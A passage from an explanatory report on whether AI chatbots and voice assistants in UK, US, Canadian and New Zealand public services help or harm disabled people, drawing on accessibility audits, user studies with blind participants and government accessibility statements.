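# Whether AI in public services helps or harms disabled people

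## What would it mean for AI in a public service to help or harm disabled people?

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) for two broad kinds of work. Some systems handle language, speech or images. They answer questions, take phone calls, match a face to a passport or turn a conversation into text. Others use records to predict or rank something about a person, such as the chance that a benefit claim contains an error. Disabled people encounter both kinds, often when money or care depends on the result, and many have their own AI tools that read, write or listen for them. To judge whether AI leaves them better or worse off, one has to know where it enters a service, how disabled people operate computers and phones, and what the service was like before.

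### One claim, from question to letter

Suppose a man in his fifties has lost most of his sight and wants to claim a disability benefit in the UK. (He is invented, and no single agency need use every tool he meets.) He first wants to know whether he qualifies. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service announced the launch of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot inside the government's phone app, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). More than 10,000 people had already asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, on matters from tax to visas, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It runs on Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, and bases its answers on official government information. Users sign in and choose to switch it on, and the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated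 into GOV.UK app* (2026). The app needs a fairly recent phone, running at least iOS 16 or Android 10, according to Computer Weekly. The United States followed in September with America.gov, a chatbot that the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services, according to Washenko's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (2026).

Next he rings the benefits line. About a million calls a month to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pass through a voice assistant that asks the reason for the call. Speech recognition turns the reply into text, and a second model sorts it by purpose. The assistant then directs the caller to a website, helps him log in to his account or connects him to an adviser. Before connecting him, it may ask a security question and pass his answer to another system, which returns yes or no. DWP says that the assistant makes no decisions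 and that callers can choose to speak to a person. Other services check identity by asking people to photograph a document and then hold the phone up to their face, a task designed for people who can see the frame.

After someone submits a claim, software may score it. An automated decision tool is software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about a person, whether or not a human signs them off. A wrongful flag occurs when a fraud model marks an honest claim as suspicious, and the claimant may notice only a delay.

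Finally, a printed letter arrives. He photographs it, and an AI app on his phone reads it aloud and explains the deadline. The app is his own. The agency did not choose it and has probably never tested its letters with it. It is assistive technology, meaning equipment or software that a disabled person uses to do something an impairment makes difficult. In a survey for the Royal Society, 64% of disabled people who use digital assistive technology, which for many of them is a smartphone, said they needed it to reach critical services.

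### How disabled people operate a screen or a phone line

A screen reader turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. It works from the page's code rather than its appearance, so a button properly labelled in the code comes out as "Send, button", while an unlabelled one may come out as just "button". The user moves around with keys or, on a phone, with swipes and taps. The focus is the place where the next key press will act. When a chatbot replies, a sighted user sees the text appear, but a screen reader user whose focus is still in the question box may hear nothing unless the designers have made the reply area a live region. A live region is a part of the page whose changes the screen reader announces without the user moving there.

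Many people who can see the screen cannot use a mouse. Some press Tab to move from item to item and Enter to choose one. Others use a switch, a single button that they press with a hand, the head or a foot. Software highlights the items one after another, and the user presses the switch when the highlight reaches the right one. If forty links and buttons come before the chat box, reaching it can take forty steps.

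Captions show speech as text, either typed by a person or produced by speech recognition. Their quality is usually measured by word error rate (WER), which is the number of words wrongly substituted, dropped or added, divided by the number of words spoken. Ten errors in a hundred words give a WER of 10%. WER counts every error equally, although losing a "not" does more damage than losing a "the". Captions are also harder to use for people who don't read English comfortably, including some Deaf people whose first language is British Sign Language (BSL).

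Voice input uses the same technology to help the speaker. It turns speech into commands or typed text, which can let someone with weak hands avoid the keyboard altogether. But it has to work with the speaker's voice, including atypical speech, which differs from most of the recordings used in training, for example because of dysarthria (weak or poorly controlled speech muscles), stammering, aphasia or deafness.

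Web accessibility is commonly measured against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international list of testable criteria in three grades, A, AA and AAA, to which most accessibility laws refer. The criteria cover whether people can perceive and operate an interface, but not whether a chatbot is right about the benefit rules. In research for the New Zealand government's *Accessible digital government services for New Zealand*, every supplier interviewed knew of WCAG and said it was difficult to understand. One had loaded the guidelines into an AI assistant so that it could ask questions about them. Among the government's own practitioners, 46% said that accessibility was not part of their organisation's daily practice.

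### Disability is not one group

In DWP's *Family Resources Survey* (2026), 16.7 million people in the UK, one in four, counted as disabled in 2024 to 2025, up from 12.9 million ten years earlier. The survey uses the core definition of disability in the Equality Act 2010, a physical or mental impairment with substantial and long-term negative effects on normal daily activities. It covers private households only, so the total leaves out people in care homes.

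The blind claimant above is not typical of the 16.7 million. Sight and hearing impairments are not among the three most common in any age group. Among disabled adults of working age, the most common impairments concern mental health (46%) and mobility (40%). Among disabled pensioners, they are mobility (68%), stamina, breathing or fatigue (45%) and dexterity (34%). Among disabled children, 61% have a social or behavioural impairment. Many people have several impairments at once, which is why the pensioners' figures add up to more than 100%. A remedy for one impairment may be useless or harmful for another.

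A voice line lets a blind caller do without a screen, but it may not understand a caller with dysarthria and is no use to a deaf caller. Text chat suits a deaf person who reads English easily, or someone whose anxiety makes phone calls an ordeal, but it works poorly for a person with severe dyslexia. Small design choices can also help some disabled people and hinder others. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes how the Government Digital Service moved its chatbot to the phone screen. The team shortened three introductory messages to one, removed the avatar, and relied on colour and contrast to distinguish the bot's messages from the user's. One message is easier than three for a person who tires quickly or has to listen to every word. But a person who cannot see the colours cannot use them to tell who is speaking, so the code has to identify the speaker as well.

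Most of these conflicts become serious only when a new channel replaces the old ones instead of adding to them. A voice assistant shuts nobody out if people can still use a web form, write in or speak to a member of staff. The usual safeguard is a human alternative, a way to get the same service from a person without penalty or long delay. Delay matters because a person with a fatigue condition may not be able to use a staffed phone line with a two-hour queue at all.

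### Judging by outcomes

AI in a public service helps a disabled person when it leaves them with a better outcome than they would otherwise have had, and harms them when it leaves them with a worse one. The outcome includes whether they complete the task, whether the answer or decision is right, how much time, energy and outside help they need, how much privacy they give up, and whether they can get a mistake corrected.

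Agencies often measure something other than whether AI helps or harms disabled people. DWP credits its voice assistant with a 21% improvement in sending callers to the right place first time, which probably does help, since callers don't have to explain themselves repeatedly. It also reports a 9% increase in "deflection", its term for moving callers to another channel, which it calls the most effective way to reduce costs. A DWP tender notice for a conversational AI platform lists call deflection among the platform's purposes. But the percentage is the same whether a deflected caller found the answer on GOV.UK or hung up and abandoned the claim.

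An average can also hide poor results for a small group. DWP reports a single success rate of 97% for its speech recognition. If one caller in fifty had atypical speech, and the system failed all of them but understood 99% of everybody else, the average would still be 97%. Nothing suggests that DWP's system is this uneven, but only test results reported separately for each group of users could rule it out. The data behind the system also leave out people who had already given up on the phone. DWP built its list of call types from 80,000 things that callers said in one week, which it describes as fully representative of the people calling at the time.

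These outcomes can also conflict. An AI app can read a benefits letter in seconds, but it often sends the claimant's name, diagnosis and payment details to a company's servers to do so. Without the app, he may have asked a neighbour to read the letter, which was slower and not private either. Claimants can reasonably make different choices. The possibility of correction deserves the most weight, because it determines how long the other failures last. A wrong refusal that nobody will reopen can leave a claimant without the money for a year.

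### The service that AI joins or replaces

Such refusals happen without AI. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about UK government departments and the NHS in England. Its *Spotlight on accessible communication*, published in August 2026, describes five complaints in which public bodies failed to record or act on people's communication needs. In one, a hospital regularly used a Deaf patient's family, including his grandchildren, to interpret for him, and arranged a BSL interpreter only three times in a two-month stay.

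The case closest to the benefits system is that of a man the Ombudsman calls Elliott, who has dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had been sending him audio documents for years. During the pandemic he applied for grants for self-employed people. HMRC refused because he had filed his tax return late, which was a result of his disabilities. In May 2021 he asked for a review and explained that he could give his evidence by phone but not in writing. HMRC promised to contact him within three weeks, then rejected the case without speaking to him. He kept contacting HMRC for 14 months, and it repeatedly promised to call him but never did. Nobody told him that a discretionary board could look at his case. When the board did, it immediately agreed that he should have the grants, worth £5,600. HMRC offered him £150 for the distress,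 but the Ombudsman recommended £1,500.

A tool that turned Elliott's spoken account into a written statement might have got his evidence in front of somebody in May 2021. A chatbot that explained the eligibility rules would have told him that a late return disqualified him. He needed a person with the power to make an exception, and software that only answers questions does not provide one.

Five complaints, all about events between 2019 and 2022, can show how a service fails but not how often. Surveys give a better idea of scale. DSIT (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, analysed responses from 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% of disabled adults said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults. Age probably explains part of the gap, since 45% of pensioners are disabled and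 digital confidence drops steeply in old age. The difference was much smaller among people who had used a government digital service in the past year, with 30% of disabled users rating the experience "very good", compared with 37% of others, and the remaining ratings were similar. This is somewhat encouraging about the services themselves, but the ratings leave out people who could not access them.

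*DPA report reveals barriers to digital government services*, published by the charity Digital Poverty Alliance in July 2026, came closer to that missing group. In its survey of more than 2,000 people, nearly one in five said they could not use digital government services without support, 26% ran into problems frequently, and 58% had had trouble logging in. DSIT found that only 13% of users had forgotten a username or password in the past year, so the 58% presumably includes many older and more minor problems. Some of the greatest barriers appeared among 18- to 24-year-olds. The published findings do not separate disabled people from everyone else, so they describe the general state of services that disabled people also have to use.

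More than half of those who struggled online rang a government helpline, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital government services increase accessibility gap*. Of these, 60% found it helpful, while others described long waits and staff who sent them back online. The technology company Cognizant paid for the research, and its head of public sector argues in the article that AI, with human support, could make services simpler. Cognizant has an interest in that conclusion, though the helpline figures do show plenty of room for improvement.

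A fair comparison therefore has to specify which service the AI replaces, and for whom. DWP's phone lines used to rely on keypad menus. A caller with steady hands and dysarthria, which can make speech hard to understand, could use those menus easily and may find a voice assistant harder. For a caller with a severe tremor, the voice assistant may be the first phone menu that works.

AI should also be compared with ordinary improvements to services. The Ombudsman praises a hospital trust in north-west England that worked with deaf patients to add alerts to their records, train staff, and set up a dashboard to track whether patients got the interpreters they needed. The share of deaf patients who reported appropriate interpreter support rose from 5% to 87%. Interpreter use rose by only 50% in a year, which is hard to reconcile with so large a jump, so the exact figures need some caution. But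 the improvement was clearly large, and it came from record-keeping, training and asking people what they needed. It would be much harder for an AI interpreting tool to improve on the trust's service now than before these changes.

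## Can people who use screen readers or keyboards operate government chatbots?

A good answer from GOV.UK Chat about a disability benefit helps a blind claimant only if he can operate the chat window. He must find the question box, send the question, notice that a reply has come, read it at his own pace and open the links in it. Someone who can see the screen but uses a keyboard or a switch must take the same steps, though they can see the reply appear. Experienced screen reader users can generally operate the best-known chatbots, with more effort than a sighted person needs. But a missing label or an unreachable link can stop a user at any of these steps, and the faults differ between chatbots.

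### Why chat is hard for a screen reader

On a computer, a screen reader tracks a reading position as well as the keyboard focus. The screen reader JAWS calls this position the virtual cursor, and the user can move it through the text without typing anything. While it is active, single letters work as shortcuts. In JAWS, E jumps to the next text box, B to the next button and H to the next heading. This works well on an ordinary web page because the page stays the same while the user explores it. A chat, however, keeps changing, and the changes happen away from where the user is typing.

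People who use screen readers or keyboards can have trouble with a chatbot before they ask it anything. Many websites put their chatbot behind a floating button in the corner of the screen. Sighted visitors notice the button at once, but it often comes last in the page's code, so keyboard users reach it after everything else. Pressing it may open a panel on top of the page. If the code doesn't move the keyboard focus into the panel, the user keeps reading the page underneath. If the focus moves into the panel but no key moves it out, the user is stuck there.

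When the user then types a question and presses Enter, a sighted person sees the question appear in the conversation with an animation below it. A screen reader user needs a live region here too, to announce a message such as "generating answer", so they can tell a slow answer from a question that was never sent.

Many chatbots display an answer as the language model produces it, a few words at a time. If each new fragment goes into a live region, the screen reader may read out broken phrases or start the message again each time it grows. If the text never goes into a live region, the user has to go looking for the answer. One remedy is to announce that an answer is coming, then add the text to the live region only in complete sentences or all at once.

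Chat updates can interrupt what a screen reader user is listening to. Government Digital Service (2016) tested live regions, parts of a page whose changes screen readers announce automatically, in a prototype for chats with human advisers. The prototype used them for new messages, the user's place in the queue and notices that the adviser was typing. VoiceOver, the screen reader built into Apple devices, broke off what it was reading to announce the change, while NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, finished its current announcement first. Both may have changed in the ten years since, but designers still can't assume that a message that works in one screen reader will work in another. The developers also warned against overwhelming people with notifications.

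A screen reader speaks an announcement only once. To recheck a date or an amount, the user has to leave the question box, move back to the answer past any links and buttons in between, and then find the question box again to ask something else. In a long conversation, the user has to search one continuous run of text unless the code marks where each message begins.

Most of these difficulties correspond to criteria in WCAG, and nine of them matter especially for chat.

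| WCAG 2.2 criterion | Grade | What it means for a chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | A | The code, as well as the visual design, marks where each message starts and who wrote it |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | A | Keys alone can open the chat, send a question and follow a link in the answer |
| 2.1.2 No Keyboard Trap | A | A user who can move the focus into the chat panel can also move it out |
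| 2.4.1 Bypass Blocks | A | Users can skip menus and other repeated material |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | A | The focus moves through the question box, buttons and answers in a sensible order |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | AA | Keyboard users can see which item has the focus |
| 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (Minimum) | AA | Banners and panels do not completely cover the item that has the focus |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | A | The screen reader can tell what each control is and what it is called |
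| 4.1.3 Status Messages | AA | The screen reader can announce progress and results without the focus moving |

A chatbot could meet all nine criteria and still be slow to use. Needing forty key presses to get back to an answer breaks none of them, as long as every press works.

### A design that works

Some researchers have built a chat window that deals with most of these problems. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching blind and low-vision people to read complex charts. The study website included a chatbot running on an OpenAI language model, and the researchers tested and revised it with a blind co-author.

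When the user sends a question, a live region that is invisible on the screen makes the screen reader announce "AI is thinking" and then read out the answer when it is available. The code marks each of the user's messages as a level 5 heading and each of the chatbot's as a level 6 heading. Screen readers such as JAWS and NVDA let people jump to the next heading of a given level with a number key, so pressing 5 moves from question to question and pressing 6 from answer to answer. Web pages seldom use these two levels otherwise, so the messages don't get mixed up with the page's main headings. Each message is preceded by a label, "You said" or "Assistant said", that only screen readers pick up. Every control also has a label, and the code manages focus and scrolling so that people keep their place as new text comes in.

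Twelve blind and low-vision people used the site in interviews that averaged more than two hours. They rated the chatbot's help in exploring a new set of data at 4.75 out of 5. That rating covers help with charts, and the researchers did not measure how quickly people found a message or returned to the question box. All the participants used a screen reader on a computer, read braille, and were working or studying, and the researchers explained the chatbot to them first. Someone who recently lost their sight and is new to screen readers might find the chatbot harder to use.

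Techniques for making webchat accessible have existed since at least 2016. The Government Digital Service's prototype from that year used skip links, which are shortcuts to the chat window, the message box, or the "Yes" button that confirms the end of a chat. It labelled buttons "Close the webchat" instead of "Close". It also tried writing "Tom said: How can I help" instead of "Tom: How can I help", which sounded more natural but could get in the way in a long conversation. A sound marked each new message, always alongside another cue, because some users would not hear it. The chatbot checklist from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, has similar items, including a clearly labelled link that skips to the chat button, live regions for new messages, and some form of access to human support. An agency buying or building a chatbot can now ask for all of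 this before signing a contract.

### What audits and user tests have found

Many chatbots lack these features. *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots* (Rajmohan, Desai and Das, 2025) reports an audit of 106 chatbots in use on the web. Some filled a whole page and others sat in a panel on a larger website. The audit used three automated tools (Google Lighthouse, PageSpeed Insights and the SiteImprove Accessibility Checker) and Microsoft Accessibility Insights, which guides a person through manual checks. The researchers also tested by hand where the automated results were unclear, for example on the order in which the focus moved.

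More than 80% of the chatbots had at least one critical accessibility issue, such as an unlabelled button, a pop-up panel that assistive technology could not use, or broken keyboard navigation. The researchers also found structural faults, meaning missing structure in the code or misuse of ARIA roles, the attributes that tell assistive technology what an element is. According to their abstract, these faults affected 45% of the chatbots, but according to their results section, they made up almost 45% of the issues.

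Yet the average accessibility score was 87.4 out of 100 in Lighthouse and 87.8 in PageSpeed Insights. Both results can be true because Lighthouse calculates its score as a weighted average of automated checks. If a page faced forty equally weighted checks and failed only the one on button labels, it would score 97.5, even if the unlabelled button was the one that sends the question. The close agreement between the two scores adds little, since PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse itself. An agency that accepts a supplier's score of 87 or even 97 as proof of accessibility has learned almost nothing about whether a blind person can send a message. (Automated tools miss other things too, which is a matter for testing in general.)

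The 80% figure also does not mean that all those chatbots were unusable with a screen reader, because a single critical issue was enough to put a chatbot in that group. Rajmohan and colleagues ranked ten chatbots by the severity of their faults and named two, ChainGPT and TaxBot, whose faults could block some users completely. The study had no disabled participants, so it did not test how much the other chatbots' faults mattered in practice. It also provides little direct evidence about government chatbots. The researchers started with 322 candidates from directories, blogs, academic papers and searches such as "top 10 chatbots in banking", and the final sample came mainly from companies, health care, education and retail. They left out chatbots that, like GOV.UK Chat, exist only on phones.

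*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) is a smaller study but more informative about blind users' experience. It examined ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Five accessibility experts took part, three of them blind people with more than 20 years' experience of JAWS. Each expert, working alone, wrote a question, read the reply and asked for more detail, then went back through the replies and copied one into another document. The experts compared notes afterwards.

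| Chatbot | While it writes | When the reply is ready | Going back to earlier replies | Copying a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Reads it out automatically | Headings such as "You said" and "ChatGPT said" | Button does not identify the reply |
| Copilot | Silent | Reads it out automatically | Headings such as "You said" and "Copilot said" | Button does not identify the reply |
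| Gemini | Announces that it is typing | Announces that it has responded, but does not read the reply | Headings containing the user's question | Button is inside a "More options" menu |
| Perplexity | Sometimes announces "Pending" | Does not read the reply | No headings; users search for the word "Response" | Button does not identify the reply |

Leporini and colleagues judged all four chatbots generally usable, and a person without a mouse could reach every control with Tab and activate it with Enter. The worst problem in all of them was that getting back to a reply took many commands. In ChatGPT, the user met several links and buttons before reaching the text. None had a shortcut to the question box, so the experts pressed E in the JAWS screen reader, which a beginner might not know to do. Lighthouse, an automated tool, had scored every page above 90%, but another, WAVE, found unlabelled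 form controls on all of them except Gemini's.

The headings in the table also suggest an improvement to He and colleagues' design. The experts found that headings alternating between "You said" and "ChatGPT said" let users move around, but not quickly, because the headings don't show what each message is about. Gemini's headings contained the user's question, so someone who had asked ten questions could go straight to the one about payment dates.

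The study had only five experts, who inspected the products with one screen reader on Windows and did not record timings. The table covers the 2025 versions, and companies change these products often, so some of the faults may be gone. A government chatbot does not necessarily have the same faults. GOV.UK Chat, for example, runs on the Claude language model, but the Government Digital Service designs the chat window, which determines what a screen reader can announce.

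Newer evidence comes from tasks closer to a benefit claim. Sözer and Karapars (2026), in *Blind and Low Vision Users' Experience With AI-Infused Banking Chatbots*, asked four blind people and one person with low vision to use the chatbots in the phone apps of three Turkish banks, one of them public. Only one participant had used a banking chatbot before. Each participant tried four tasks at each bank: finding the price of gold, checking the remaining limit on a credit card, reviewing the day's spending and sending a rent payment with a description. Half of the 60 attempts succeeded. The rent payment succeeded at only one bank, where three of the five participants managed it.

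No chatbot gave any sound or vibration to show that it had received a question, was working on it or had finished, so people waited a few seconds and then began to search for the reply. Sometimes the reading position landed at the end of the new reply instead of the beginning, so they moved up the screen, read an older reply, and concluded that the chatbot had misunderstood them or had not answered. Buttons inside the replies led to other parts of the app, and users who pressed them left the chat without realising and struggled to get back. The screen readers read tables row by row, but the banks had arranged the information in columns, so people got wrong information. All five normally coped with banking apps by memorising the layout, but a conversation has no fixed layout.

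The bank with the best-labelled controls had the worst results, with 6 successes in 20 attempts. The most successful bank, with 15 out of 20, answered mostly in plain text and rarely sent people elsewhere in the app. Three people still called the worst-performing bank's chatbot very easy to use, probably because they met so few of the usual obstacles. The satisfaction ratings that agencies collect may therefore be a poor guide to whether disabled people can complete their tasks.

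Sözer and Karapars had no sighted comparison group, and some failures were unrelated to accessibility. For example, only one of the chatbots could calculate a remaining credit limit. But a sighted person does not lose a reply that is in front of them, so the interface did cause the problems with silence and lost position. Participants often blamed themselves for choosing the wrong words.

### GOV.UK Chat, from test to launch

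The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility statement for the GOV.UK app* also covers GOV.UK Chat. The testing company Zoonou last tested the public version on 22 December 2025 against WCAG 2.2 level AA, using a range of assistive technology on iOS and Android. The agency released Chat to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026, and more than 7,800 people had used it by the official launch on 14 May. The agency knew of the faults below when it launched Chat.

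The most serious problem is that people who navigate with an external keyboard on Android cannot select individual links inside Chat's answers. This fails criterion 2.1.1, which is grade A, the most basic level. It also undermines a safeguard. Before anyone asks a question, the app warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the answer against its sources, and the Government Digital Service describes the links to official guidance as an easy way to do that. Someone whose hands are too weak or unsteady for a touchscreen can read on an Android phone that they may qualify for a benefit, but they cannot open the page that would confirm it and would have to look for it on the GOV.UK website. Elsewhere in the app, keyboard users may be unable to reach all the content on both iOS and Android, and on Android it is sometimes hard to see which item has the focus.

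The Government Digital Service first promised to make the focus easier to see on Android by July 2025, then postponed the repair to October 2025, then June 2026, then September 2026. After the December test, it added the fault with Chat's links to the statement, with a target of June 2026 that also moved to September. The same audit led it to downgrade the iOS app from fully to partially compliant, because of the trouble with external keyboards. When the agency updated the statement on 10 September 2026, it still listed both faults with the September date.

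Another fault is that, in very long answers, the screen does not scroll to follow the screen reader or the link highlighted by the keyboard, so the words being read or the link can end up hidden behind other parts of the screen. A person with no sight may never notice, but someone with low vision who listens and looks at the same time loses the text, and a sighted keyboard user may press Enter on a link they cannot see. The Government Digital Service considers this fault outside the scope of the accessibility regulations and has no immediate plans to prioritise it.

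For keyboard users, that classification is open to question. Criterion 2.4.11 does not allow other content to cover the focused item completely, and the agency itself describes a highlighted link hidden behind other parts of the screen. The agency may have concluded that part of the link stays visible or that users can scroll to it, but it does not explain its reasoning. Either way, keyboard users have to guess where they are.

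People who use VoiceOver or its Android equivalent, TalkBack, are better served. The statement lists no fault that would stop them sending a question in Chat or hearing the answer, and the app mostly works with both screen readers. When the Government Digital Service moved Chat from the web to the phone, it made sure that screen readers announce the character limit on questions, so that blind users learn of it before a question is cut short. The question box still works when people enlarge the text on their phones. The agency has also fixed faults elsewhere in the app. TalkBack used to announce "Double tap to activate" on plain text instead of on the button beside it, and the Android home page had a logo where a screen reader user would expect a heading.

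This is good evidence that Chat passes most technical checks with a screen reader, but not that blind people find it easy to use. Neither the launch announcement nor the agency's account of the design gives separate results for disabled users. A criterion-by-criterion test could also easily miss some of the faults that stopped people in the Turkish study, such as a reading position that lands at the end of a reply.

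For now, the Government Digital Service still offers its website, most of which people can navigate by keyboard or speech recognition and listen to with JAWS, NVDA or VoiceOver. Keyboard users who can't use Chat miss a new convenience but can still use the website.

### Canada puts the chat on its own page

Canada's federal government has chosen a different layout. Its chatbot, AI Answers, answers questions using information from government websites and is due to launch in the 2026–27 financial year, according to the Government of Canada's *Guidance for the design of AI help applications on Canada.ca*. People asked it 7,851 questions in three trials between June 2025 and January 2026 (Government of Canada, 2025). It runs in a browser on its own page, which shows a title, a short notice that the answers are not official advice, a link to the terms of use, and then the question and answer.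 Each answer has a section headed "Check your answer and take the next step", with a link.

The Government of Canada's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells departments that build their own AI help to open the chat on a new page, from a link or from an overlay at the bottom of the screen. On a separate page, users can't get trapped in a floating panel or accidentally move into the page underneath, and the screen reader announces a page title on arrival. Government of Canada (2026) calls for AI applications to look and behave consistently across its websites, mainly so that people trust them. Consistency also helps blind users who rely on memorised layouts.

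The bottom overlay is less clearly a good idea. During the trials, 2.0% of visitors clicked a banner fixed to the bottom of the contact page, compared with 0.8% for one at the top, so the Government of Canada decided to put its banners at the bottom. A banner that stays on the screen while the page scrolls can cover the item that has the focus, a problem that criterion 2.4.11 addresses. Click rates for all visitors don't measure whether this happened to the few who were using a keyboard. A plain link in the text avoids the problem.

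The trials also found that some people did not scroll down to answer the chatbot's follow-up questions, so the team added an indicator that there was more below. A screen reader user who cannot see the indicator needs an announcement instead. The trial results cover accuracy, languages and feedback in some detail but do not report whether disabled people could use the service.

### Why it helps to publish known faults

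The UK's faults are easier to criticise than Canada's because the Government Digital Service has published them in a statement. An Android keyboard user who reads it can go straight to the website. Otherwise, they might keep trying to open a link and assume, as the Turkish participants did, that they were doing something wrong. Users can also report a problem that is not on the list, ask for information in another format, such as braille or BSL, and find out which body enforces the regulations.

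Publishing the faults also puts pressure on the agency. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* covered the launch in May, described the faults listed in the statement, and reported that the government had not confirmed whether it had fixed any of them. One fault, which the agency wrote in 2025 that it did not plan to fix, has since been resolved. iPhone users can now combine AssistiveTouch, an on-screen substitute for gestures and buttons, with Reachability, which brings the top of the screen within reach of a thumb.

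The latest statement also covers a test version of the app, which Zoonou examined on 23 July 2026. On Android, people using switch control could not reach the "Vehicles" and "Licence" buttons on the driving screen. On some screens the focus moved in an illogical order, and on the iOS messages screen the screen reader announced no heading. These features are still in development, so the Government Digital Service can fix them before the public depends on them, as it did not do with Chat's links.

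New Zealand publishes less information that people can use to hold it to account. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Accessibility statement* for the Govt.nz app, which does not mention a chatbot, lists similar faults, including buttons with no clearly visible focus and a "pin to home" function that screen reader users cannot operate. It describes some workarounds, such as an iOS setting that makes the focus easier to see, and says the website has all the same service information. But it gives no dates for the repairs, so people cannot tell whether they are late.

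## Are a chatbot's answers a good substitute for web pages or a person?

Even if the Government Digital Service fixes every fault in GOV.UK Chat's window, so that the blind claimant can send a question and hear the reply as easily as anyone else, he still has to learn what he needs to know. A web page gives him everything its author thought relevant, and he has to find the part that concerns him, while a chatbot gives him the part that matches his question. An adviser can ask him questions in return. Asking a chatbot for a single fact is often easier than searching through pages. But benefit rules have many conditions and exceptions, and in an experiment published in 2026, screen reader users learned more from linked pages than from a chatbot, often without noticing the difference.

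### What sixteen screen reader users learned

For *Q&A or Document-Based?* (2026), Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues wrote short encyclopedias about two invented worlds, Solana and Dominion, so that participants would have no prior knowledge of them. Each encyclopedia had 25 linked documents on subjects such as history and government, including an index and several diagrams. Sixteen people who use screen readers, 13 of them totally blind, explored one world by reading the documents and the other by questioning a chatbot, in two 90-minute sessions on separate days. The researchers varied which world and which method came first.

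People read the documents as accessible web pages on their own computers. The diagrams were 3D-printed raised sheets on a tablet that described each part aloud when someone touched it. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with all 25 documents loaded. The researchers saw it make no factual errors, so wrong answers cannot explain the results.

After exploring, participants described the world without going back to the documents or the chatbot. A researcher mapped the topics they mentioned and the connections they made, then checked the map against the documents.

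| Average per participant | Documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents seen | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Main topics in the map | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Connections in the map | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Errors in the map | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Error rate | 12% | 26% |

The chatbot's one advantage was that its maps were more densely linked for their size, probably because a single answer could join facts from several documents. Participants then had to apply what they knew to a dilemma, such as whether Solana's leaders should modernise its kinship laws. They raised more topics and made fewer errors after reading the documents than after using the chatbot. Six people could not give a coherent answer in at least one session. One failed both times, and four of the other five failed only after using the chatbot.

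Ten of the sixteen thought they had learned more from the chatbot, but only four of those ten had. Nine felt more confident answering questions after using it, but none of them did better with it. Eight preferred it overall. As with the Turkish banking chatbots, people's opinions of the tool were a poor guide to how well they did with it. The Government Digital Service analysed 45 responses to a follow-up survey in its GOV.UK app study. Of those users, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Even a much larger survey could not have shown whether people had missed something.

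Cipriano and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reading takes more effort, which may help people remember the material. The documents were also already organised, while people using the chatbot had to work out a structure and think of questions at the same time. Nine participants had trouble getting an overview from the chatbot, and six did not realise that an overview might help.

The study's sample of sixteen people is small, and its raised diagrams gave the document condition an extra way of learning that government web pages do not offer. The researchers cannot separate the diagrams' effect from that of the documents. They also had to choose when to count a chatbot answer as a visit to a document, and did so when it contained about five consecutive sentences' worth of that document. That choice affects the 11.4 and 9.3 figures, but not the maps.

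Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to public services. The documents were better than most real ones, since every page worked with a screen reader and could be reached from an index. Participants also answered from memory, whereas a claimant filling in a form can ask the chatbot again. The results are therefore most relevant to the early stage of a claim, when someone is still finding out what help exists.

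### Asking for one fact

Nine of Cipriano's participants said the chatbot made it easy to find a particular fact, and seven described having to hunt for facts through the documents. One liked getting answers "as opposed to having to read 30 pages to find out". These are impressions from interviews; the researchers did not time the searches. In the Government Digital Service's own tests, Chat was also faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to using its search box, according to the tool's public record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). The gain over browsing may be larger for someone who has to listen to each page, but the record has no separate results for disabled users.

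Researchers in Italy have directly studied how conversational AI compares with screen readers. Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues' *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* reports an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people that explored what conversational AI could add to their browsing. Several of the same researchers described a similar experiment in 2024, in Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues' *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*. In that experiment, each person uses both a screen reader and a conversational tool called ConWeb on the website of the city of Bari. ConWeb reads a page's code, sorts the contents into a tree, and lets the user move around it by talking.

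The four tasks were to find out how to book an online appointment, which services people visit most, how to request an electronic identity card and how to pay the waste tax. In an earlier pilot on Wikipedia pages, three of four participants completed their tasks. Users said that navigating took less mental effort and that asking direct questions was an efficient way to find things. The sample was tiny, but their comments match what Cipriano's participants said about single facts.

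In all four Bari tasks, the user knows from the start what to look for. Someone who needs an identity card, for example, can ask for one by name. The tasks fairly test a common kind of visit to a government website, but they cannot show whether people discover something they did not know to look for.

### The exception nobody asks about

Straight answers are risky for some questions about disability benefits. Trendall reported that when GOV.UK Chat launched, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it would spare people a long search through government pages for "a straight answer".

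Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. People over State Pension age normally cannot make a new claim and have to apply for Attendance Allowance instead. But someone whose PIP award ended less than a year ago can claim again for substantially the same condition. PIP has a mobility part, worth up to about £80 a week, while Attendance Allowance pays nothing for help with getting around.

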